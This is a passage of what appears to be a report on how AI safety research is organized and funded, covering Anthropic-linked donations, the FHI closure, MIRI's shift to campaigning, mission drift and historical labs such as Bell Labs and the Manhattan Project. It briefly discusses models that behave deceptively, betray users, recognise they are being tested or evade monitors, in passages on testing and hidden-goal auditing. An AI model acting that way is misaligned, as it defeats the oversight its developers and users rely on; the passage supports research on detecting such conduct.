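Little of this money is available yet. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until next spring, KSL reports, and charities working on global health and animal welfare also hope for donations. The pledges by Anthropic's founders are apparently not legally binding. In 2022 people left their jobs to start safety organizations with money from the founder of FTX, but within months the exchange collapsed and the money was gone. Anthropic has real revenue, but its shares could still fall by half before its employees can sell them. People starting new organizations would be wise not to hire in anticipation of these donations.

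Donors will also need people to judge the proposals. In November 2025 Coefficient Giving had three grant investigators on its technical safety team, which awarded more than $140 million that year. One of its staff guessed that only 30 to 60 people in the world did serious evaluation of AI safety grants. If funding grows much faster than the number of evaluators, founders may wait longer for a decision, or get one from a donor who can't check their plans.

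Whether founders or money are scarcer depends on the founder. A well-known senior researcher with a plan could probably raise several million dollars in late 2026, but there are few such people. Kidd thinks the field worsens this shortage by giving researchers more status and pay than founders. Mehta, however, was willing to found an organization and could not get it funded. New donors could help people like him by paying for short trials and for someone to judge the results, which would cost much less than funding every applicant for a year.

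### Does the field need more research groups?

Some people who want more spending on AI safety would not spend it on new research groups. In a review commissioned by Rethink Priorities, Michael Dickens recommends advocacy instead, such as talking to policymakers and drafting laws. He argues that technical research already gets considerably more money. The review's executive summary cites "quick estimates" that efforts to get safety ideas adopted receive less than 10% as much funding as research. Dickens also argues that many grantmakers are already looking for neglected research ideas, and that research works best when there is plenty of time, which he doubts there is.

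Dickens did not seriously try to measure the difference in funding himself, and did not assess any alignment projects. His review therefore supports giving additional money to advocacy, but it does not show that another research group would be a waste. His argument will be stronger if Anthropic's engineers, once they can sell their shares, prefer to fund the kind of work they know best.

It also matters less for a group that would do something existing ones don't. STABL, a new nonprofit research organization, justifies its founding this way. Its founders expect advanced AI to transform society, but only as fast as people and institutions can change. They think too few organizations take both the technology and these limits seriously. They treat alignment as only one of several defences, and they think the most neglected is society's resilience, meaning its ability to limit the damage when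 other defences fail.

One of STABL's projects is to measure how close AI is to automating AI research. Its founders argue that most people who study this already expect an explosive acceleration, and that the resulting "lack of intellectual diversity" makes them likely to repeat each other's mistakes. They plan to keep giving AI agents open-ended research tasks, as Kirgis and colleagues did.

This is a better reason to found an organization than a surplus of applicants. METR or FAR.AI could hire the applicants, but they would find it harder to hire a team that disputes their assumptions. STABL's founders have assumptions too, and researchers who expect AI to struggle with open-ended work may be slow to notice when it no longer does.

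## Closures, changes of course and mission drift

If AI agents became good at open-ended research, STABL would have to decide what to do about its founding assumption. It could close, take up different work or join a larger organization. It could also keep its name and donors while its staff slowly shifted to other work.

### Four endings and a test

In a closure, the organization stops and nobody takes over its work as a whole. In a pivot, it survives but deliberately and publicly changes its main work. In an absorption, a larger body takes over its staff or projects, and the organization no longer makes its own decisions. Mission drift is a gradual move away from an organization's stated purpose without an openly argued decision to abandon it. Unlike the other three, drift usually has no date, so people often disagree about whether it has happened.

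To tell drift from learning, it helps to ask whether the organization said beforehand what would change its mind, and whether it argues openly for the change so that people who disagree can answer.

Suppose that after three years, the five lie-detector researchers are selling software that checks chatbots for factual errors. If they met their kill criterion, published the failed detectors and explained why they were moving on, they changed course because of what they had learned. It was mission drift if the software began as a way to pay the rent and drew in another researcher every few months.

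The test does not show whether a change was wise. Few organizations fully pass its first part, because hardly any write kill criteria for the whole organization. It also helps to ask who gains from a change, because an organization that risks its funding by changing course is more likely to believe the reasons it gives than one that attracts investors by doing so.

### The Future of Humanity Institute

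The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005, with three years of funding, to study humanity's long-term prospects. It hired its first technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012 and had about 40 staff at its peak. Oxford closed it on 16 April 2024.

FHI changed subjects without drifting from its mission. It began mainly with the ethics of human enhancement and wound most of that work down around 2010, when AI and catastrophic risks looked more important. This was consistent with the "opportunistic research agenda" Bostrom had announced in 2006, under which the institute would move to wherever new insights seemed most valuable. Its main detours came from a lack of money. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, recalls doing less relevant research to pay the bills, and says a £0.9 million project for the insurer Amlin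 was not a natural fit.

Sandberg, who worked at FHI almost from the beginning, blames its end on "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". The institute belonged to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which controlled its hiring and accounts. Getting one small grant into FHI's account took 308 emails after the funder and the university had both approved it. In 2018 Open Philanthropy gave FHI £13.3 million, then the largest donation in the faculty's history, but much of it remained unspent because the faculty had little capacity to hire and then, in 2020, froze FHI's hiring. The faculty also froze FHI's fundraising that year, and in late 2023 it announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts.

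The faculty has never given its side in detail. Its chair declined to comment for Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, and Oxford said only that it regularly considers "the best structures" for its research. Bostrom says the university told him it lacked the capacity to manage FHI. Other people gave Ough a fuller case against the institute, saying that staff travelled without risk assessments and left the faculty paying for a guest's forgotten SIM card. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who used to work there, wrote that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran its programme for young researchers, resigned in 2021 with a letter saying that Bostrom delegated badly and put his own research ahead of relations with the university.

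In January 2023 Bostrom published and apologized for a racist email he had written in 1996. The university suspended him while it investigated, and in August it told him it did not consider him a racist. It also told him the email had nothing to do with the closure, but his suspension left FHI without a director for months when it most needed one to negotiate.

Most of Ough's sources came from FHI, so the public record probably favours the institute. Even so, Sandberg concedes that it "did not invest enough in university politics". The Global Priorities Institute, which studied similarly large questions in a more conventional academic way, outlasted FHI in the same faculty. A group could therefore survive under the faculty's rules, at least if it published work that philosophers recognized as philosophy and took more care over relations with its host.

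More money could not have saved FHI, because only the university could hire its staff and spend its grants. The staff discussed appointing a chief executive to work alongside Bostrom, moving to the physics faculty or an Oxford college, and leaving the university, but they were reluctant to give up Oxford's name. FHI's largest team, which worked on AI governance, did leave in 2021 and has done well as an independent organization. Bostrom now wishes he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020. While a research group is still on good terms with its host, it should find out whether it can take its grants and staff elsewhere.

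### MIRI's move from research to campaigning

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has changed course more often than almost any other organization in the field. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that a more intelligent system would also be more moral. Yudkowsky concluded that this was wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. It later spent years building a community of people concerned about the risks of AI, then worked on the mathematics of idealized agents. In 2017 it started a programme that involved more engineering, and it kept most of that work private.

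That programme was meant to find a new foundation for AI that would be easier to align than neural networks trained in the usual way. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, wrote in its *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that the programme had "largely failed". He and Yudkowsky thought it was moving too slowly, given how soon very capable AI might arrive. Some staff left, and others tried to rescue parts of the work.

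The larger change came in 2023. MIRI (2024) explained that policy and communications would probably take priority over research from then on. Its new aim was an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. It had lost hope that alignment researchers would succeed in time, and some of its staff had found GPT-4 more impressive than they expected. The public and politicians had also taken warnings about extinction more seriously than MIRI had predicted. Malo Bourgon moved from chief operating officer to chief executive at about the same time, according to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024).

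MIRI clearly passes the second part of the test, because it gave its evidence and printed a colleague's dissent in a footnote. The colleague, Lisa Thiergart, argued that research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term and that MIRI should do more technical work to support regulation.

On the first part, MIRI's record is mixed. In 2020 Soares said that a field working to a deadline should abandon slow projects, which anticipates the later reasoning. But the three possible futures that MIRI listed at the time all involved alignment research, and none was a political campaign. Its stated mission, to make the long-term future go well, is also so broad that MIRI has pursued it both by trying to build superhuman AI quickly and by trying to stop everyone from building it.

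One commenter on the announcement thought MIRI had given up too early. This person estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever developed original approaches to alignment, and said many of them shared the same background assumptions. The commenter noted that physics had also looked stuck before Einstein, and thought alignment could be solved within ten years. In a poll of most of MIRI's researchers in autumn 2023, the median forecast for human-level AI was nine years, so even this optimistic schedule might have been too slow for them.

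Another reader of MIRI's 2024 announcement predicted on the Effective Altruism Forum that MIRI would gain little political influence but would put people off technical research. Any such effect has been too small to stop the number of technical researchers from growing. MIRI's political influence is harder to judge. MIRI (2025) reports that members of Congress said its bestselling book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, had affected their thinking, but they may have said so out of politeness, and no government has agreed to a halt.

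The pivot was financially risky. In 2020 Open Philanthropy had provided more than two-thirds of MIRI's donations, and MIRI did not know how many of its past funders would pay for campaigning. It could take the risk because gifts from 2020 and 2021 had left it with large reserves, and it held no fundraiser between 2019 and December 2025. According to MIRI, 155 returning donors gave 62% of the money raised from individuals in the December 2025 fundraiser, and 195 new donors gave the rest. Large reserves let an organization act on what it has learned without first persuading its donors, but they also leave donors who paid for research with little say when the research stops.

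MIRI's budget for 2026 still includes $2.3 million for "Research", but most of this pays for work on governance. Only a small amount of technical alignment research remains. A funder would learn more about what an organization now does from its staff's recent work than from its budget headings.

### When the leader goes to a company

Anthropic may appear to have absorbed NYU's Alignment Research Group. Bowman, the professor who led the group from 2022 to 2024, is now on long-term leave and works on technical safety at Anthropic. His leave began in 2022, and his university page says he was spending most of his time leading a research group at the company, so that work overlapped with much of his time leading the NYU group. He continued to advise research at NYU but took no new students, and NYU's *Advising and Admissions* page directed applicants to his colleagues.

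Anthropic does not appear to have taken over the group. The NYU Alignment Research Group describes itself as a set of researchers and refers visitors to their individual pages for publications and funding, so there may never have been much of an organization to take over. The group may also still be active. McAleese's table lists it as having ended in 2024, but NYU (2026) announced that it had joined a Microsoft programme for testing AI systems and received $25,000. The announcement still names Bowman as one of the leaders, so either it or his own page is out of date.

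Nobody seems to have published an explanation of what happened, so the drift test cannot be applied. OpenAI's reassignment of the Superalignment team is a clearer case of absorption. The NYU case shows the risk of depending on one professor, who can leave for a company without breaking any promise.

### Ought and Conjecture

Ought was a nonprofit that studied how to break a hard question into small pieces, so that people or AI systems could answer each piece without seeing the whole. It hoped this would let people supervise reasoning too long or difficult for any one person to check as a whole. To apply the idea, Ought built Elicit, a research assistant that finds and summarizes scientific papers. In 2023 Elicit became a separate public benefit corporation with outside investors, and most of Ought's work moved to the new company.

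Ought's leaders argued publicly for this direction. They wanted developers to supervise the steps an AI system takes, not just its results, and thought building a research assistant was a good way to learn how. The objection is that customers pay for faster literature reviews whether or not anyone learns about alignment from them. Such a tool also helps people who are trying to make AI more capable. Ought was open about changing course when it moved to a company, but the mission could still drift if the product kept improving while the safety research behind it stopped. A company in this position could guard against that by stating each year which alignment question its product had helped to answer.

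Connor Leahy and Sid Black, both from EleutherAI, founded Conjecture with Gabriel Alfour in London in 2022. It was a company from the start, and they planned to fund alignment research through investment and products. Its early work included interpretability, and it published a retrospective on its first eight months that discussed its failures. In 2023 it turned to "cognitive emulation", an attempt to build AI systems out of limited parts whose reasoning people could follow, and it argued openly for the new agenda.

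Anonymous critics wrote in 2023 that Conjecture did weak research and had no clear plan for balancing profit against safety. The second complaint matters more for judging drift, since sales can crowd out research at any start-up. If a start-up adopted a rule before it had revenue, such as reserving a fixed share of staff for research, outsiders could at least see when the balance had changed.

### Three contested changes

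#### OpenAI's legal structure

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit that promised to work "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In 2019 it created a subsidiary that could take investment, with a limit on investors' returns, because it expected to need billions of dollars for computing power and staff. In December 2024 it proposed turning the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. A group that included former employees urged the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop this, since the nonprofit's control legally put the mission ahead of profit. OpenAI then agreed to leave the nonprofit in control. It completed the change in October 2025 and removed the limit on investors' returns. The nonprofit then held about 26% of the company and kept the power to appoint its board.

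OpenAI gave some warning in its 2018 charter, where it said it expected to need substantial resources, but it did not say it would one day offer investors unlimited returns. OpenAI argued for each step in public, so the change is better described as a series of pivots than as drift. But the nonprofit's control now depends on its directors being willing to use it against a company whose investors stand to lose a great deal, and the attempt to fire Altman in 2023 showed how hard that can be.

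#### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause training more capable models if it could not put the required safeguards in place. It removed this pledge in February 2026 and would no longer pause alone unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. It argues that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. The new policy relies more on published plans and risk reports.

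Anthropic made this decision openly and had partly prepared readers for it. In the 2024 version of the policy, it had said that it might lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same level of danger without equivalent protection. Critics can reply that Anthropic knew in 2023 it would have competitors, and that a promise to pause is mainly useful when competition makes pausing hard. Anthropic passes most of the drift test, but people who joined or supported the company because of the pledge have good reason to feel misled. Its later support for pacing the whole industry is consistent with its argument, but Anthropic was then asking others to agree to something it had once promised to do alone.

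#### The UK institute's new name

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, objected to the shift away from bias. Ministers presented the change as a sharper focus, though they had not published any conditions for narrowing the institute's scope.

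Alignment researchers lost less from the institute's change of name than first seemed likely, and less than researchers who study bias did. Within months the institute had launched the Alignment Project, which became one of the largest funders of academic alignment research.

### How to close well

An organization that closes well leaves behind work that other people can use. The lie-detector researchers, for example, could reserve the last two months of their grant for closing down. They would put their code, test data and deceptive models in a public archive, with a licence and enough instructions for a stranger to run them. They would write up the detectors that failed, and one of them would agree to answer questions for a year. Staff also need early notice, help finding work and permission to continue their projects elsewhere. Any remaining money should go back to the donors or, with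 their consent, to a group doing similar work.

FHI documented its history better than it handled the practical side of closing. Sandberg's report has a section on where the institute failed and an appendix showing how its stated goals changed from 2005 onwards, so readers can check for drift themselves. But the institute lost the ability to update its website in 2022. In March 2024, a university IT worker told Lewis Hammond, one of the remaining researchers, that FHI was closing and that he would have to return his computer.

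Few groups publish anything like Sandberg's report, although the founders of the Lightcone Offices and Redwood's former chief executive also wrote frankly about what went wrong. The people who know most about a failure are usually looking for jobs, and in a small field their next employer may read what they write. Donors may not want attention drawn to a grant that achieved nothing. Secrecy also makes it harder to learn why a project failed. Soares could not tell whether MIRI's 2017 programme had failed because of poor execution, the difficulty of the problem or a flaw in the theory, and outsiders could not help him decide because MIRI had published so little of it.

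Funders could pay for the retrospective separately, so that nobody has to write it unpaid while applying for jobs. They could also agree at the start that an honest account of a failed project will not count against the next application.

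## Past research institutions as models

People who plan alignment organizations tend to look for models among famous successes such as Bell Labs and Los Alamos, because historians and management scholars keep studying these, while failed research groups seldom leave a full record.

The argument for modeling alignment research on a past institution has four premises: the institution succeeded, its organization caused the success, the conditions that supported it still exist, and alignment resembles the problem it solved. The first premise is usually not disputed. Someone who accepted it and gave each of the other three an independent 70% chance of being true would be only about 34% confident that all four held.

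### Survivorship bias

It is hard to show that an institution's organization caused its success, because similar institutions that failed get little attention. Suppose 200 laboratories open, of which 180 give their scientists long contracts and a free choice of subject, and 20 set strict targets. If 5% of each kind become famous, a historian who studies the ten famous ones will find that nine gave their scientists freedom. The historian may conclude that freedom caused their success, although both kinds of laboratory were equally likely to become famous.

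Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and David Liddle, who had worked at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), founded Interval Research in 1992 with about $100 million and many talented researchers. Allen closed it in 2000, and few people recommend it as a model. Large national projects fail too. Japan's Fifth Generation project spent ten years, from 1982, trying to build a new kind of intelligent computer, and the industry went in another direction. Anyone who credits PARC's success to patient money and gifted staff has to explain why they were not enough at Interval, though neither case proves that the design was bad.

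### Bell Labs

Bell Labs was the research arm of the Bell System, which ran most of the American telephone network. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) reports that in 1956 the Bell System controlled 98% of the country's long-distance telephone facilities. Its manufacturing company, Western Electric, made more than 90% of telecommunications equipment. Regulators allowed the monopoly a set rate of return, so telephone customers in effect paid for research that might not be useful for decades. When a device worked, Western Electric could make it and Bell's telephone companies would buy it.

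In 1950 Bell Labs had 6,000 employees. A third of them were scientists and engineers, about 1% of the country's total, including four future Nobel laureates in physics. The staff invented the transistor and founded information theory. The laboratory's reputation rests on a few extraordinary results like these rather than on volume, since the Bell System filed only about 1% of American patents between 1940 and 1970. Any employer able to hire so many of a country's best scientists might have produced some of those results. Still, the monopoly's income clearly mattered, because the laboratory's successive owners cut back its basic research after the government broke up the Bell System in 1984.

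AI companies have a great deal of money but no guaranteed return, and they compete to release models. Large companies in other industries have also retreated from science. Ashish Arora and colleagues argued in 2020 that universities and start-ups had not fully replaced the old company laboratories, which could combine many disciplines on one practical problem. *The reorganization of the American innovation ecosystem* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2025) found that patents now draw less on novel science. This drop is correlated with large companies' withdrawal from research, but the correlation does not prove that the withdrawal caused it.

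The monopoly that paid for Bell's research also kept others from using it. In 1956 the company settled an antitrust lawsuit by agreeing to license 7,820 patents free of charge and to stay out of other industries. Watzinger and colleagues estimate that over the next five years, other companies' patents cited Bell's 17% more than they would have otherwise. The increase was 32% among start-ups and individual inventors and about 6% among large, old companies. The published version, *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (2020), compares Bell's patents with closely matched ones from elsewhere and finds that the increase lasted but occurred only outside telecommunications. Within telecommunications, Bell's telephone companies still bought from Western Electric and refused to connect anyone else's telephones.

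An AI company that publishes a safety method likewise removes only one obstacle, because outsiders could improve a published lie detector but could not install it in the company's model. Bell's research also moved towards telecommunications after the settlement, because that was the only business it could still enter. Even a very secure laboratory tends to work on what suits its owner's market. A funder of alignment research can copy Bell's long commitments and its practice of keeping researchers close to engineers, but would have to find income that doesn't depend on controlling who uses the results.

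### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project had almost unlimited money and one goal, to build an atomic bomb before Germany could, but its leaders knew too little to plan the whole project in advance. *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011) recounts a meeting in October 1942 at which General Leslie Groves, the director, asked how accurately scientists could estimate the material needed for a bomb. They said within a factor of ten, so if they estimated 100 pounds of plutonium, the true figure might be anywhere from 10 to 1,000. Groves compared himself to a caterer told to expect between ten and a thousand guests.

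He therefore built factories before the research was finished and pursued several methods at once. Two plants used different processes to separate uranium-235, the kind of uranium that can sustain a chain reaction. Reactors made plutonium as an alternative to uranium-235. At Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, most of the effort went into a "gun" that fired one piece of material into another. A small group worked on a backup, implosion, which used explosives to crush a plutonium core.

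By the summer of 1944 the Manhattan Project was in trouble with both uranium and plutonium. Neither uranium plant was enriching its product enough, and plutonium turned out to be unsuitable for a gun-type bomb. Earlier measurements had used plutonium from a cyclotron in Berkeley, but the first samples from a reactor split spontaneously five times as often, so a plutonium gun would have started its chain reaction too early and fizzled.

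Robert Oppenheimer, who ran Los Alamos, reorganized it around implosion within two weeks. He also suggested using thermal diffusion, a separation method the project had rejected at the start, to enrich uranium slightly before the other plants enriched it further. The three rival processes became stages of one production line. Lenfle concludes that managers running several approaches can move people between them, combine them or add new ones, as well as choosing the best one.

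Alignment researchers could likewise combine tools that two teams developed as competitors. For example, a probe on a model's internals that takes little compute might pick out suspicious conversations for a slower monitor to read. Oppenheimer's way of ending the plutonium gun project is also worth copying. He kept its staff and equipment available for a month so that the laboratory could resume the work with no more than another month's delay if the alarming measurements proved wrong. Researchers who test a method only on small models and assume that a frontier model will behave the same way risk a mistake like the one made with the cyclotron samples.

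Lenfle argues that his findings apply beyond wartime because other projects face the same kind of uncertainty. They do, but their funding is less comparable. Groves could build a plant for each promising method, whereas a nonprofit with five researchers has to choose. Lenfle and a co-author write, in a paper quoted in Acquisition Talk's *The Manhattan Project did not follow so-called “best practices” for management* (2020), that experienced project managers react with distaste when they hear how the project really worked. The Manhattan Project is the wrong model for anyone who wants central control and a firm schedule.

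#### What would play the part of the Trinity test?

On 16 July 1945, the Manhattan Project tested an implosion bomb in the New Mexico desert, in the Trinity test. The bomb exploded with the force of about 20,000 tons of TNT, showing clearly that the design worked.

A single explosion is enough to show that an explosion is possible, but an alignment test has to show that something will not happen. If a model behaves well in all of *n* independent trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that it betrays its users in fewer than one task in a million would therefore take about three million trials without a failure, all representative of real use. Even that would prove little if the model could tell it was being tested.

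Even if alignment researchers adopted everything else about Los Alamos, they would still lack a clear test of whether they had finished. The nearest substitute may be an exercise in which one team trains a hidden goal into a model and another tries to find it. The first team knows the answer, so it can tell whether the second team succeeded. But a planted goal may be easier to find than one that developed during ordinary training.

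#### Counting the workers

Hobbhahn compared the alignment field with the Manhattan Project's 130,000 workers. Most of those workers built or ran factories, because the bomb's material was hard to produce. Uranium-235 makes up 0.72% of natural uranium, so even a plant that wasted nothing would have had to process about 139 kilograms of natural uranium for each kilogram of uranium-235. Los Alamos employed a few thousand people. Most of the 400,000 people on the Apollo programme worked for contractors that built rockets, spacecraft and equipment.

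Counting alignment in the same way would mean including some of the people who make chips and build the data centres on which safety experiments run. A fairer comparison is between the roughly 1,000 full-time technical safety researchers in 2026 and the 2,000 scientists and engineers at Bell Labs in 1950. By that standard the field is about half the size of Bell Labs, which is small, but not too small by a factor of a thousand.

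Comparisons with huge projects also assume that more people would help. Newton worked out the law of gravitation without a staff, and 400,000 assistants would not have made him faster. Alignment may need one missing idea, a great deal of engineering, or both, and the number of people who worked on a project in 1944 doesn't show which.

### The Laboratory of Molecular Biology

The Laboratory of Molecular Biology (LMB) in Cambridge belongs to Britain's Medical Research Council. In *Building for the future*, its director, Pelham (2013), thought the lab's most important difference from a university department was that over 80% of its money came from one source, for five years at a time. The council's core funding for the lab from 2012 to 2017 was almost £170 million, or about £34 million a year, which is more than the Alignment Project's whole first round of funding.

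The laboratory did not give its groups fixed budgets, and they shared most of the equipment. The council reviewed the laboratory as a whole, so every group gained when the others did well. The laboratory's managers hired young scientists and mostly let them choose what to work on, with some guidance. When Greg Winter was up for a permanent post in the 1980s, Fred Sanger suggested that he apply his protein engineering to antibodies instead of enzymes. Winter later adapted antibodies for use as medicines.

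Luka Gebel, Chander Velu and Antonio Vidal-Puig studied the LMB's archives and interviewed its scientists for an article published in 2024. According to IfM's *Study explores the strategy behind one of the world's most successful labs*, the LMB keeps its groups small but gives them overlapping expertise, and its managers prioritize equipment that several groups want. King's College London's *A management strategy for scientific breakthrough* (2024) adds that the laboratory judges a team partly by whether others in the institute adopt its tools, and has no strict publication targets for tenure. The laboratory reviews projects every five years and may end them. King's calls this a "fail fast" approach, although five years is much longer than the Google DeepMind team's two-week limit.

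The evidence that these habits caused the success is weak. Gebel and colleagues chose a laboratory with an "almost mythical status", as Velu put it, and neither account of their study mentions a comparison with a less successful one. Pelham was defending his own institution's funding. Some of the laboratory's prestige came with its founders. Sanger already had a Nobel Prize when the laboratory opened in early 1962, and Max Perutz, John Kendrew and Francis Crick won theirs that year for earlier work. Their talent may have attracted the stable funding, which may then explain only part of the laboratory's success.

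The laboratory produced nine more Nobel laureates over the next half-century, which suggests that it remained a good place to do research after its founders' early successes. One of them, Venki Ramakrishnan, moved there from the United States because he thought he needed long-term support to work out the structure of the ribosome, which makes proteins in cells. His decision is better evidence of the value of stable funding than the number of prizes is, because it shows what a scientist with a hard problem was looking for.

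An alignment institute could copy much of this without a war or a monopoly. Its groups could share a computing cluster and a team of engineers, and its director could reward groups whose software others used. The review every five years would be difficult, because reviewers can't check an alignment agenda the way biologists check a proposed protein structure against X-ray measurements. If the institute had one main funder, a mistaken verdict could also damage all of its groups.

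### Xerox PARC

Xerox, the photocopier company, opened PARC in California in 1970. Within a few years its researchers had built the Alto, a personal computer with a mouse and a graphical screen, as well as the laser printer and Ethernet, a way of connecting computers. Xerox made a great deal of money from laser printers, contrary to the popular story that it wasted all of PARC's inventions, but it never sold the Alto as a mass-market product. The Alto's successor, the Star, came out in 1981 at about $16,000 per workstation. Apple, whose staff had visited PARC in 1979, launched the Macintosh in 1984 at about $2,500.

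PARC was far from Xerox's main offices, and the managers who would have had to sell its computers understood copiers better than computers. Bell's researchers could get their inventions manufactured more easily, but Bell still left many unused. A 1934 government investigation cited by Watzinger and colleagues found that Bell owned or controlled 9,255 patents and actively used only 4,225.

Whether PARC failed depends on whose interests count. Xerox lost an opportunity, but the public got better computers from other companies. A donor to alignment research should be just as happy if a safety method is adopted by a competitor as by the lab that developed it, and happier still if every lab adopts it. But Apple could make money from a graphical interface, whereas a safety method that slows a model or delays a launch might not be used by any company.

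The five lie-detector researchers could reduce that risk by asking before they start which engineers at a company would run the detector and how many false alarms they would tolerate. One of the five could later join those engineers for a few months to get it working. This would take less work than building a perfect detector that nobody had agreed to use.

### Calls for a Manhattan Project or a CERN

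In May 2023 the economist Samuel Hammond called in Politico for a Manhattan Project for AI safety. He wanted the leading companies to share their plans in confidence, and the government to build highly secure data centres where researchers could develop and test the riskiest models. This would address a weakness of outside research, which depends on each company's goodwill for access to its models. But gathering the best researchers and the most powerful models in one place could also speed up the development of risky AI.

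The name makes that outcome more likely. In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to race for artificial general intelligence. Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk, called such a race suicidal because nobody knew how to control the system it would produce. Hammond and the commission cited the same precedent for nearly opposite purposes. The original project offers little help in choosing between them, because its leaders agreed on what they were building and mainly feared that Germany would build it first.

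CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, looks like a more peaceful model. European governments founded it in 1954 to share the cost of machines that few could have afforded alone, and university scientists from many countries use it for their experiments. People mean different things by a "CERN for AI", and at least two of the proposals were not mainly about safety. In 2017 the psychologist Gary Marcus wanted an international effort to teach machines to read, and in 2025 the European Commission used the comparison for a €20 billion plan to build very large computing centres.

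In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), Lewis Ho of Google DeepMind and colleagues considered four bodies, including an "AI Safety Project" that would give leading researchers large amounts of computing power and access to advanced models. The main objections they raised were that the project might draw safety researchers away from the companies that most need them, and that companies might refuse to share their models for commercial or security reasons.

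The second objection concerns the weakest part of the comparison. CERN owns its accelerators, so it can decide who uses them. A safety laboratory could own its computers, but it would have to borrow frontier models or train its own. If it borrowed them, it would need the companies' consent, as METR does now. If it trained its own, its member governments would be paying for another frontier developer, with the dangers that brings. CERN's founders also agreed to publish its results, while a laboratory that studied how models evade their monitors would have to keep some of its findings secret.

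## Which form suits which problem

A CERN-style laboratory would need frontier models for some of its work, but much alignment research doesn't need them. No single form of organization suits every problem, so a funder or founder needs a way to choose one for each problem. Economists have modelled part of that choice, whether research belongs in a university or a company.

### Freedom or direction

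*Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation* (Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein, 2008) assumes that scientists like to choose their own work and will accept lower pay to do so. It cites a study of biologists with several job offers, which suggests that this freedom is worth roughly 20 to 30% of salary to them. A university can credibly promise this freedom, but a company can't, because its managers can always tell the scientists it has hired to work on whatever pays best.

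In a simplified version of the model, a stage of research succeeds with chance *p* if the researcher works on the useful question, and success is worth *V*. A company pays a wage *w* and makes sure the researcher works on that question, so its expected gain is *pV* − *w*. A university pays a lower wage *u*, but its researcher picks the useful question with chance *a*, so its expected gain is *apV* − *u*. With *p* = 0.5, *a* = 0.6, *w* = 1 and *u* = 0.5, the company's expected gain is 0.5*V* − 1 and the university's is 0.3*V* − 0.5. The company does better when *V* exceeds 2.5. When *V* is between about 1.7 and 2, only the university's expected gain is positive.

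In the original model, the wage gap depends on *a*. If doing disliked work is as bad for a researcher as losing *z* in pay, the company has to add (1 − *a*)*z* to the wage, and it does better when *pV* > *z*, after simplifying. In the example *z* is 0.5/0.4, or 1.25, which again gives *V* > 2.5.

*V* is smaller the further the research is from a finished product. Suppose a product worth 6 needs two more successful stages. A company should do the last stage, because it would gain 2 and a university only 1.3. Success in the earlier stage is therefore worth 2. A university should do that stage, because it would gain 0.1 and a company would only break even. Aghion and colleagues prove that the best plan never has a university do a stage after a company has done one, even if some stages are much harder than others.

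They also show that moving research into companies too early can make it less likely to succeed. In one example with eight stages, the best plan leaves the first three to universities and has a 7.8% chance of completing all eight. If a company takes over after the first stage, the chance falls to 4.4%, because at company wages it hires only about two scientists for the second stage. The example sets the university wage at zero, which exaggerates the difference.

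Universities have a further advantage if researchers who ignore the useful question sometimes find a better one. If their other work is worth 0.5 on average, the company does better in the one-stage example only when *V* exceeds 3.5.

The model's largest omission for alignment is access to AI models. It uses the same *p* for the university and the company. If the question is about a frontier AI model and the university's *p* without access is only 0.1, the university's gain falls to 0.06*V* − 0.5, and the company does better at every *V* for which either is worth funding.

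The basic model also assumes that managers know which question is useful. If they are right only 70% of the time, the company in the example does better only when *V* exceeds 10. Since nobody knows which alignment agenda will work, 70% may be too high. Aghion and colleagues also deliberately set aside benefits that a company can't capture, which are a large part of the case for safety research. For example, a company gains little from paying for a method that prevents an accident at a competitor, even though the public gains a lot. Finally, the model has no self-employed researchers and doesn't treat state institutes or focused research organizations (FROs) separately.

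### Matching problems to forms

Six properties of a problem cover most of what the model omits.

- Does the work need a frontier model? If so, does it need the weights, or only the model's answers?
- How many people have to work under one plan?
- How soon will the researchers find out that they are wrong?
- Can anyone say when the work is finished?
- Does the result matter only if outsiders believe it?
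- Does a developer have to adopt the result before it makes anyone safer?

The table applies these to five problems. The choices are judgements, and the last column gives the facts that would change them.

| Problem | Deciding properties | Best form | Second | What would reverse the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training methods for production models | Frontier access, adoption | Company safety team | Independent institute using open models, with a company willing to try the results | The method costs the company speed or sales, so it has a reason to drop the work |
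| Independent testing of a new model | Outside credibility, frontier access | Independent institute that takes no payment from developers | State institute | A law gives the state institute access, or the tests need classified knowledge |
| Interpretability of small open models | Fast feedback, few people, no special access | University group | Independent researcher | Findings on small models turn out not to hold for large ones, which favours a company team |
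| Mathematical theory of agents | Slow feedback, no clear finish | University group under a tenured professor | Independent researcher with a grant of several years | The idea is too odd for thesis examiners, which favours the independent researcher |
| Shared software tool | Clear finish, many people | FRO | Volunteer collaboration | Researchers disagree about what the tool should do, which favours an ARPA-style programme |

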